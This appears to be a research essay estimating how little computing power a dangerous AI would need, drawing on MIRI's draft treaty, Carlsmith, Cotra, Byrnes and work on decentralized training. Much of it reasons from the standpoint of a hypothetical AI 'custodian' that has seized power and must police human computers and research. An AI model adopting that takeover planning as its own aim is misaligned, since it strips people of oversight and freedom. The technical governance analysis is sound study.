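| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁶ |

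After two and a half years at the slower rate, the treaty would allow people only one unmonitored H100. After ten years, inspectors would have to monitor a laptop a quarter as fast as the one in the earlier examples. At 10× a year, they would have to monitor laptops within five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

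Lowering the limit would also be a political problem. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A custodian could lower the limit without anyone's approval, but it would still have to keep collecting machines that had been legal the year before from people who had come to depend on them.

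The custodian would also have to know how fast to lower the limit. The middle band in MIRI's draft, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, has a second use here. Inspectors can test models trained in that band to see whether a given amount of compute produces more capable models than it used to. Without a band like this, a custodian might learn that the compute requirement had fallen only when somebody trained a rival.

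### Restricting research as well

MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they give three reasons for it. First, AI needs steadily less compute. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps, such as the transformer, which would give inspectors little warning. Third, someone might find a completely different approach to AI that works, perhaps one that needs far less compute than current methods.

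The restrictions would cover better AI chips, methods that make general-purpose AI much stronger or cheaper to train, and ways to spread training over many places outside the monitored facilities. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. The draft that accompanies the book would also restrict training methods suited to consumer hardware and research into any kind of AI beyond machine learning.

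A research ban would make the compute ceiling easier to set, because compute is a better guide to an AI's ability when methods don't change. If a treaty halted progress in algorithms and data, the ceiling could stay where it was, and MIRI suggests that researchers might be able to reliably predict what a given amount of compute could produce.

It is less clear whether anyone could enforce such a ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to building the best models. Governments could interview them, track their employment, place auditors in some organizations and reward whistleblowers. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as the United States and its partners did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. American law already treats some facts about nuclear weapons as secret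 from the moment anyone discovers them.

But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics of AI. The drafters expect most researchers to obey because those researchers want to stay within the law and keep their jobs. People living under an AI that had seized power might not want to obey its rules. The drafters also admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to work on an alternative kind of AI, and that intelligence agencies could easily miss them.

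A custodian would presumably be better at surveillance than any government. But a ceiling on computing was attractive because the custodian could enforce it by counting machines, without monitoring people's thoughts. A custodian that must also police research comes closer to Tegmark's Gatekeeper, which tracks what each researcher is trying to do.

### Whether a hard cap needs a research ban

Forethought replies that MIRI may have overestimated the need for a research ban. The draft treaty assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, a rate that analysts measured while companies were training ever larger models. Under a hard cap, methods whose benefits grow with scale would bring much less progress. The cap would stay effective longer than MIRI's calculation implies, and governments would have less reason to restrict research.

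At 1.58× a year, the rate that Gundlach's figures give for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundredfold margin would last ten years instead of four. Ten years is too long an estimate for MIRI's ceiling, because 10²⁴ FLOP is a million times more than 10¹⁸, and people training at that limit could still get most of the benefit of the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Forethought's argument is stronger for lower ceilings, so it applies better to a custodian that allows only small computers than to the treaty it was written about.

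The argument also applies mainly to the steady fall in the compute AI needs, and less to a sudden jump. The scale dependence of today's methods is weak evidence about an unknown kind of AI. Forethought warns that post-training may not follow the same pattern and calls its policy conclusions possible implications. A custodian that accepted even a small risk of a surprise could leave research alone under a low compute ceiling, but one that accepted almost no risk would still be tempted to ban research.

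### Letting compute grow while algorithms wait

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI, proposes nearly the reverse in *AI 2040*. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would agree to pause software progress around 2030, when AI was about to start improving itself very quickly, but computing power would keep growing. According to Forethought, training runs would rise from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035.

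The argument for this is that AI ability may be safer when it comes from more compute than when it comes from cleverer methods. Developers with plenty of compute can use very large models that reason in readable text, which people can check. If compute is limited, they might turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people cannot read.

But if the most important improvements work best at scale, Plan A would make them more valuable and easier to find. Forethought therefore thinks that attempts to hold back algorithms would be less effective while compute kept growing.

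Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises another objection, that the plan would let computing power build up and so make AI improve itself much faster if the agreement collapsed. By its reading of the plan, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make AI's self-improvement about five times faster. At that rate, self-improvement would run 25 times faster than in 2030 if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A transition that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

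Unused algorithms would accumulate as well. Companies could keep looking for better methods as long as they published them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could use all the forbidden methods at once, on far more hardware than existed when the pause began.

The plan would deter the United States and China from cheating by letting each destroy the other's data centers. The United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. Forethought doubts that a government would notice cheating quickly enough, and doubts even more that it would retaliate, because it would expect to lose its own data centers in return. A custodian that already controlled every data center would not need this arrangement. But as long as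 people held a stock of powerful machines, one algorithmic advance or one failure of surveillance could make all of them dangerous at the same time.

As an alternative, Forethought suggests freezing the construction of chips and chip factories and letting software advance slowly. The main drawback is that new abilities would come from cleverer methods, which is probably less safe than getting them from more compute. Better algorithms, unlike better hardware, would also probably leak to secret projects. Legitimate projects could make leaks less useful by choosing methods that work only at large scale, or by designing their software to run very badly on anyone else's chips. A custodian that built people's computers could apply the same idea to hardware, supplying machines that handle medical records well but train neural networks poorly.

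Forethought is unsure which plan is safer but leans toward starting with a freeze on hardware, because a government can add computers later much more easily than it can take them away. The same reasoning counts against Yudkowsky's ceiling, which starts high and requires confiscating more computers every time methods improve. If a custodian could guess how far the compute requirement would eventually fall, it could set the ceiling below that level at the start and never have to lower it.

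## How little computing could a dangerous AI need?

The compute needed to build a rival cannot fall forever, because any AI has to do some arithmetic, though a simple extrapolation would take it down to the level of a calculator. Nobody knows where it would stop falling. The best evidence comes from the human brain, but that can only show that a certain amount of computing is enough. It is far harder to establish what amount is too little, which is what a custodian needs to know.

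### What a brain does in a second

Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to perform mental tasks as well as a person. Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than thirty experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to forecast advanced AI.

The method he trusts most counts signals between brain cells. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which cells signal to one another, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one, the total is

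(10¹³ to 10¹⁵) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

As a check, Carlsmith looked at parts of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scaled up the computing this takes to the whole brain. He gives these results less weight because the retina may not be typical and nobody is sure what the visual cortex does. He also used physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

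Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. A single H100 chip can sustain about 10¹⁵. The laptop from the earlier examples, at a trillion FLOP/s, would run a mind that needs 10¹⁵ at a thousandth of human speed, so one day's thinking would take nearly three years. This assumes that someone has written the right software, which may be very hard, and that the machine has enough memory.

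He also warns that none of his methods gives a minimum for computing power, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. Brain cells have to grow, feed themselves and signal through slow, noisy fibers. An engineer who understood what they were computing might get the same result with far less computing power.

### A lifetime of learning

Carlsmith's estimate covers running a mind that already exists. To estimate the cost of training one, Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, treated growing up as a training run. An intelligent person reaches peak productivity at around 32, after about a billion seconds of life:

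10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra calls this the lifetime anchor. It was one of several biological starting points she used to forecast when companies could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. The anchor is roughly three times the training compute of GPT-3, and it happens to equal the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The laptop would need about 32,000 years to do that much arithmetic.

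Cotra did not think 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. DeepMind had already used about 10²³ on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, so a company could easily have paid for ten times as much if the result would transform the economy. AI systems also learned far less than people do from the same amount of experience, and GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She guessed that even if a human lifetime was the right comparison, developers would need about a thousand times more compute, or 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used about that much and drew on six more years of research, but it has not made the economy grow ten times faster.

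Her thousandfold adjustment reflects how inefficient AI was in 2020, but a custodian planning for centuries would care more about how efficient it could become. GPT-3 was trained on text that would take a person 3,000 years to read. It is a bad sign for the custodian that people manage with a tiny fraction of that text, because it means better ways of learning must be possible.

One objection to the lifetime anchor is that it leaves out what babies inherit from evolution. Cotra suggests that evolution may have given them some grasp of faces, language and the way objects behave, and AI developers would have to find or train equivalents. If all of evolution counts as part of the training run, the total includes the computation done by every animal brain since the first neurons. She puts that at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a hundred trillion times what GPT-6 Astra took to train.

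The usual reply is that evolution could pass on very little information through the genome. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and some of that describes the rest of the body. That is too little to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses individually, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, is built from about 100 million similar units and runs more or less a single learning algorithm.

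The size of the genome limits how complicated the inherited design can be, but a short design can still be very hard to find, like the combination to a safe. Cotra makes a similar point with mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. She calculates that if the cost of training a good learner depended mainly on genome size, an AI that picked up new video games as quickly as people do would have cost a little over two million dollars in 2020, but researchers had tried to build such systems and failed. Still, people wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search blindly, because they can study working brains, and much of neuroscience depends more on microscopes than on data centers.

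### The gaming computer and the 286

Byrnes thinks Carlsmith's central estimate is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years refining the software. The card does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

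He takes the low end of Carlsmith's ranges for the number of synapses and for the FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He then argues that the true figure could be perhaps a hundred times lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't have to imitate its cells. He compares this to imitating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer who wanted a perfect imitation needed a PC about a thousand times faster, but looser imitations, which copied what the games did and skipped many details of the hardware, ran well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

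Byrnes says he has no justification for the factor of a hundred. When he wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on Metaculus, a prediction site, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans. That is more than three thousand times the speed of his gaming card, although the forecasters were considering a less demanding test than doing science like von Neumann.

Humans may also be a poor guide to the minimum computing needed for particular kinds of work. Byrnes quotes a 2018 interview in which Paul Christiano pointed out that a superhuman chess player needs a much smaller "brain" than an insect's. By Byrnes's rough figures, a network with fewer than 50 million weights can play at that level, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. People once thought chess took the full power of the human mind. Christiano thought science made better use of a brain than chess does, but he could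 imagine an AI as smart as a crow outdoing people at science and engineering if it were designed for that work.

*Foom & Doom 1* extends the claim to training. Byrnes expects that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a different kind of learning algorithm closer to the brain's. He guesses that one gaming card could train it from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. If the comparison is with GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the card nearly eight years. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could do it in two weeks.

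Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested much lower figures. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably get a mind with human intelligence and speed to run on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if people eventually got one running on a home computer from 1995, though he did not know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand. A custodian that meant to rule forever would have to plan for both timescales, even though neither would matter to a company.

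Byrnes knows of no written argument for these claims. He finds one objection to the 286 plausible, that the chip is too slow for live video, which requires a few operations for every pixel of every frame. That would not rule out a rival that wrote plans or programs without processing video. A 286 can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he doubts that this is enough for the knowledge a capable mind requires.

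The table compares the figures. Yudkowsky said nothing about training, so the last row assumes that the 1995 computer performs about 10⁸ operations a second and that its AI learns for a billion seconds, as in Cotra's calculation.

| Estimate | Speed to run it (FLOP/s) | Compute to train it (FLOP) | Training time on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's median under the lifetime anchor | not given | 10²⁷ | 30 million years |
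| Lifetime anchor | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 32,000 years |
| Byrnes | up to 10¹⁴ | about 2 × 10²² | 630 years |
| Home computer from 1995 | about 10⁸ | about 10¹⁷ | 28 hours |

If the true minimum were the figure in any of the first three rows, a custodian could let a person keep one laptop indefinitely, provided that people could not combine too many laptops. If it were the figure in the last row, one laptop would have far more computing power than a dangerous AI needs.

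Byrnes argues from the fact that brains exist, which proves that some algorithm can do all this on modest hardware, but not that anyone will find it. By his own account, dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict one another, and decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced a working copy. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where they would be so profitable. But he says a simple idea can still be hard to find, and gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize.

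If he is right, a compute ceiling would fail in at least two ways. He thinks researchers working with toy models are the most likely to find the new algorithm, and those models would run on almost any computer that a custodian allowed. He also guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take zero to thirty person-years of work. A custodian that relied on seeing rivals improve gradually would have very little warning.

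### The record of large-scale AI

So far, the evidence favors people who think powerful AI depends on scale. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecasts and found that her most contested assumption had held up. AI had improved since 2020 mainly because companies built giant data centers, and the scaling laws had mostly continued to work. Yudkowsky had objected that some new kind of AI would make her calculations irrelevant, but none had appeared by early 2026. Her forecast was still decades too late, mostly because she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%.

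Language models have also kept improving since Byrnes predicted that they would fall short. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. The transformer, the largest known improvement in the methods behind these models, saved far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, challenged Byrnes more specifically. By Byrnes's account, Cannell expected training to take about a thousand graphics cards instead of one, because of the memory required. Cannell argued that squeezing the brain's knowledge into a small memory would make using it take more computing. Byrnes replied that language models already store knowledge compactly, yet GPT-3 seems to do about ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the comparable part of the brain. The exchange still led him to lower his probabilities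 a little. Even Cannell's figure would not reassure a custodian much, because MIRI's drafters became unsure that human inspectors could find a data center once it had only about a thousand chips.

The record since 2020 shows how much computing current methods need, but it is much weaker evidence about the minimum, because companies that can buy more chips have had little reason to look for the smallest machine that would work. Byrnes's algorithm is still hypothetical, and his low estimates deserve less confidence than the measured numbers, but nothing in the record rules them out.

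A custodian could use its own computers to search for the smallest rival that works, rather than rely on argument. If it found one that could run within its limit on human computing, it would know that the limit had to be lower. If it found none, it would have good evidence that the limit was low enough, but not proof, because showing that a fast method exists is usually much easier than showing that no faster one does.

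### What fits in a small memory

Memory may be easier to reason about than speed. A slow computer can finish a long calculation if it runs for long enough, but running longer doesn't increase how much it can store. To some extent, it can recompute what it cannot store. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses, so he had the computer regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step. But this works only for details that follow from a rule, and facts about the world still have to be stored.

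In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights to measure how much a model can hold. For the main measurement they used random data, which contains no patterns, so a model could do better than chance only by memorizing it. As they gave the models more data, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. With ordinary text, the models memorized until they were full and then began to rely more on general patterns.

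Other experiments have found that models store fewer bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per weight using invented facts, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), very small transformers trained to memorize random labels stored about 0.8 bits per weight. The smallest stored about 4,900 bits in total, or roughly 600 bytes.

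The next table applies these rates to three memory sizes, assuming that each weight is stored in two bytes, a common format, and that weights fill the machine's memory.

| Memory | Weights that fit | Stored at 0.8 bits each | Stored at 2 bits each | Stored at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte | 500 | 50 bytes | 125 bytes | 225 bytes |
| 1 megabyte | 500,000 | 50 kilobytes | 125 kilobytes | 225 kilobytes |
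| 1 gigabyte | 500 million | 50 megabytes | 125 megabytes | 225 megabytes |

As plain text, the kilobyte model could hold a sentence or two, the megabyte model something between a long essay and a short novel, and the gigabyte model between 80 and 400 novels. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen could raise these amounts up to fourfold, if the weights still held as much information. No algorithm could fit more than eight billion bits into a gigabyte. The kilobyte estimate is the least certain, because none of these experiments used a network with only 500 weights, but it would have to be enormously wrong for a model that small to be dangerous.

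It is harder to say how much a rival would have to know. Byrnes at first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes, the amount a person would accumulate by permanently remembering 100 bits every second for 25 years. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The new limit exceeds the 24 gigabytes of memory on his gaming computer's RTX 4090, but he kept his original probabilities.

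If a rival needed 10 gigabytes, a custodian could allow machines with one gigabyte, and people could still do a lot of useful computing. Even a megabyte was enough for the word processors and spreadsheets of the 1980s. But a rival might need far less knowledge than a person has, since a person also remembers things like faces, tunes and the way home. Byrnes himself thinks that people's main advantage over current AI is working out how to do unfamiliar things, which has little to do with how much they have stored.

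A program can also look facts up instead of memorizing them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a free online database. A program that can search the database needs none of those weights. A memory limit would therefore have to cover disks and memory sticks as well as the chips inside the computer, and people would have to keep most of their libraries on paper again.

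### Why a general predictor cannot be simple

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a theorem that might seem to promise a floor. His 2006 paper, *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, deals with programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if, after some finite number of mistakes, it is always right. The complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that does its job. Legg showed that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n, then

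K(p) ≥ n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or on the predictor. In other words, a predictor that can learn all sequences up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

Every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. For any predictor, one can build a sequence in which each term is the opposite of what the predictor outputs given the earlier terms, so the predictor is wrong every time. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the recipe for it consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions.

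This theorem sets a minimum length for a very general AI, and so a minimum amount of memory to hold it. It does not set a minimum number of FLOP, because a program's length does not determine how long it runs. For example, a very short program can learn any sequence that some other program generates within a set time limit, by trying all possible programs in turn and using the first one that fits the digits so far. But each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, so this method would be impractically slow on complicated sequences. The theorem does not show how much of that time a more efficient program could save, or how much longer that program would have to be.

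The limit on program length is also weaker than it looks. A rival AI would have to predict the world it lives in, not learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. The sequence in the proof is constructed only to defeat one particular predictor. A learning program can also start short and gain complexity from its data. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* guesses that 64 kibibytes of machine code (about 65,000 bytes) could hold a program that trains and runs a transformer. Almost everything else in a finished language model is weights, which the program sets during training.

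### Running copied weights

All the estimates of training compute assume that people have to train a dangerous AI from scratch. Anyone with a copy of a finished model's weights only has to run it, which for language models takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and producing one token takes about 2 × N. Training therefore takes as much compute as producing 3 × D tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the same compute could have produced about 900 billion. A person talking nonstop at an ordinary pace would need around 9,000 years to say that much. Scott Alexander made the same comparison in *Biological Anchors*, estimating that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that can run it would take tens to hundreds of years.

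Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimate by the forecaster Holden Karnofsky that training might take several hundred million times as much computing as a year of operation. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap. If future rivals resemble brains more than language models, a computer fast enough to run one could also train it within a couple of decades.

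The table shows what two slow computers could do with models that already exist. One of these models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3. It has 21 billion weights but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, and OpenAI designed it to run on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. The speeds in the table count only arithmetic. Real machines would be slower because they also have to fetch the weights from memory.

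| Model | Approximate size of the weights | Laptop at 10¹² FLOP/s | Home computer at 10⁹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 (2019) | 250 megabytes | 4,000 tokens a second | 4 tokens a second |
| Largest GPT-2 (2019) | 3 gigabytes | 330 tokens a second | 1 token every 3 seconds |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 350 gigabytes | 3 tokens a second | 1 token every 6 minutes |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 13 gigabytes | 140 tokens a second | 1 token every 7 seconds |

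The laptop would need about 10,000 years to train gpt-oss-20b, but it could run the model faster than anyone can read. Small models released since then are probably better for their size. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason a given quality of output keeps getting cheaper to produce. As the largest models improve, distilling them produces better small models. People under custody could thus obtain a model of a few gigabytes with abilities they could never have produced on the computers they were allowed.

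A custodian would hardly fear gpt-oss-20b as a rival, but it might worry about people using the model to write software or look for better algorithms. The greater danger would come from the strongest models at the time of the takeover, including the custodian's own predecessors. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but even a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, would take up only about 500 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Byrnes expects the weights of any powerful AI to end up on the black market sooner or later.

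A limit on training compute would not affect such a drive, and a limit on speed would only make the model answer more slowly. A limit on memory would be more effective, because a computer with one gigabyte of total storage could not hold gpt-oss-20b no matter how long its owner waited.

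## How much could many small or slow computers add up to?

Fifteen computers with one gigabyte of storage each could together hold gpt-oss-20b. Arithmetic adds up in the same way. One phone would take more than half a million years to do the arithmetic that went into GPT-4, but a billion phones could in theory do it in an afternoon. What is safe therefore depends heavily on whether a custodian limits the speed of each device, the computing that goes into any one project, or all the computing that people do.

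### One machine at a time

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers to countries such as Russia and China, and the limit applied to each machine separately. From August 2000, an exporter needed a license to send those countries any computer that could do more than 28 billion theoretical operations a second. A few months later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, judged the whole system ineffective. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), buyers could link slower computers, which needed no license, into clusters that reached about 70 billion operations a second. An institute in India, one of the restricted countries, had already built a cluster from ordinary parts. Government advisers had looked at three other ways to measure a computer's speed, but all three still measured one machine at a time, so none solved the problem.

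A limit on projects avoids this mistake. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, caps a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP. But whoever enforces such a limit has to know what the computers are doing, since a weather forecast and a training run both consist largely of additions and multiplications. A custodian would only have to count machines to enforce a limit on all human computing, but everyone would then share a single allowance.

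### What the sums allow

The table shows how long five devices would take to do 10²⁴ FLOP, a rough estimate of the computing in a human lifetime of learning. Nobody knows whether that is enough for a rival AI. The Apollo Guidance Computer took 23.4 microseconds to add two short whole numbers, so it would have been slower at floating-point work than its row suggests. The home computer is Apple's Power Mac G4, the first personal computer to pass a billion FLOP/s, according to MacTech's *Apple Unveils Power Mac G4 and Cinema Display* (1999). The phone's speed is a round number for a recent model, including its graphics chip.

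| Device | Operations a second | Basis for the speed | Alone | A million together | A billion together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a calculator | 1 | Assumed | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ years | 32 billion years | 32 million years |
| Apollo Guidance Computer | 4 × 10⁴ | Time per addition | 800 billion years | 800,000 years | 800 years |
| Home computer of about 2000 | 10⁹ | MacTech | 32 million years | 32 years | 12 days |
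| Phone | 10¹² | Assumed | 32,000 years | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| H100 | 10¹⁵ | MIRI | 32 years | 17 minutes | 1 second |

Calculators look safe under any interpretation. If all eight billion people pressed calculator buttons day and night, they would need about 4 million years to do the required computation. Together they would be as fast as eight home computers from 2000, which is less than a hundredth of the speed of one phone.

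It matters a great deal whether a limit applies to each device or to all devices together. One home computer would need 32 million years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a custodian that looked only at single devices could hand them out freely. But a billion of them would need only 12 days. Even the Apollo computer is not obviously safe in large numbers, because if everyone on Earth had one, together they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a century.

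At the other extreme, nobody could assemble a billion H100s. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. At the table's speed, they would do 10²⁴ FLOP in about a minute.

If a custodian wanted all human computing together to take at least a thousand years to do that much, the total speed could not exceed about 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is the speed of 32 phones, or 32,000 home computers from 2000, for the whole world. Shared equally among eight billion people, it is 4,000 operations a second each, a tenth of the speed of an Apollo computer.

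### What sharing the work costs

These times assume that computers can divide a job among themselves with no overhead. In practice, memory becomes the limit before speed does. With about 20 tokens of text per weight, roughly the ratio recommended in the Chinchilla paper, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model with about 90 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights fill 180 gigabytes, and training needs several times that for intermediate results. A home computer from 2000 with 100 megabytes of memory could hold less than a thousandth of the weights. The Apollo computer had only 2,048 words of rewritable memory, so storing one copy of the weights would take about 45 million Apollo computers.

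The machines also have to communicate. In the simplest way of sharing a training run, each machine keeps a full copy of the model and learns from its own portion of the text. After every step, the machines exchange their corrections to the weights so the copies stay identical. Epoch AI calculates that if DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, were trained this way over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days. The run has about 235,000 exchanges, so training would take about 5,000 years.

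In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the copies can go much longer without communicating. Their method, DiLoCo, lets each site train its own copy for H steps. The sites then average the changes they have made:

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ_old − θ_m).

Here M is the number of sites, θ_old is the set of weights they all started from, and θ_m is the set that site m has reached. The sites use Δ to update the shared model, then all continue training from the result. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) matched ordinary training with eight sites while communicating 500 times less.

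Later projects have also compressed what the sites send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. By the usual rule, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half of MIRI's ceiling. Each site sent only the largest changes, rounded to two bits, which made the messages more than 146 times smaller. The sites communicated for an average of 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so they spent 94.5% of the time training. The model did about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which learned from nearly twice as much text.

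But each of Covenant's volunteers had to supply at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips faster than the H100, rather than a home computer, partly because each site had to hold the entire model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, removed the need to hold the entire model by cutting it into seven stages and giving each participant only one. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The pool was 63% as efficient as H100s in a data center.

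That run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, so on average the 330 machines did as much arithmetic as seven or eight H100s. At the same pace, they would need a little over four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A pool of consumer machines can train a real model, but so far only at a scale well below that of the leading companies.

Adding participants also brings diminishing returns. Workers that train separately for a while learn partly overlapping things, and averaging their results loses some of what each has learned. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), which linked workers in three countries, found that extra workers did not speed up the early part of training as they would in a data center. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as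 a data center, and a billion would need nearly 60 times as much. The billion home computers would then take almost two years instead of 12 days. Nobody has tested the pattern with anywhere near that many sites, and newer methods may improve on it. *SPICE* (2026), for example, reports that quality falls less as the number of copies grows if each machine sends smaller messages to more partners.

Larger pools of machines also fail more often. If each machine runs for an average time T before it fails, a pool of N machines runs for an average of T/N before one of them fails. Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A billion home computers that each failed once a year would produce about 32 failures a second. If all the machines had to wait for each repair, they would never finish a step.

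In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google's engineers simulated training on 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year. A conventional system did useful work only 18% of the time. Splitting the chips into 16 groups that did not wait for one another, and letting each group continue without its broken chips, raised this to 86%.

### Why slow computers are easier to link

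Most of this research tries to keep fast chips from sitting idle. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026), eight A100 chips trained more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit internet links than over a data center's network, until the researchers compressed the messages between them. Slower chips would have spent a smaller share of their time waiting, because each message would have taken them longer to compute.

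Covenant-72B has 80 layers, each with nearly 900 million weights. A computer at a billion FLOP/s, with enough memory for one layer, would take about 1.7 seconds to pass a single token through it. The result is a list of 8,192 numbers, which a home connection at 60 megabits a second can send to the next computer in about 2 milliseconds. An H100 would finish the same arithmetic in under 2 microseconds, so sending the result would take a thousand times longer than computing it. A custodian that slowed people's processors but left them today's internet and plenty of memory would therefore remove much of the difficulty of pooling those processors.

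A different delay would take its place, because training happens in order. At this speed, each token would take about seven minutes to pass through all 80 layers and back, and the computers can't update the weights until that is done. A run with as many updates as DeepSeek-V3's would last at least three years no matter how many computers joined, unless they also divided the work inside each layer, which requires much more communication. Three years is much longer than 12 days, but a custodian that had counted on 32 million years could have far less time than it expected.

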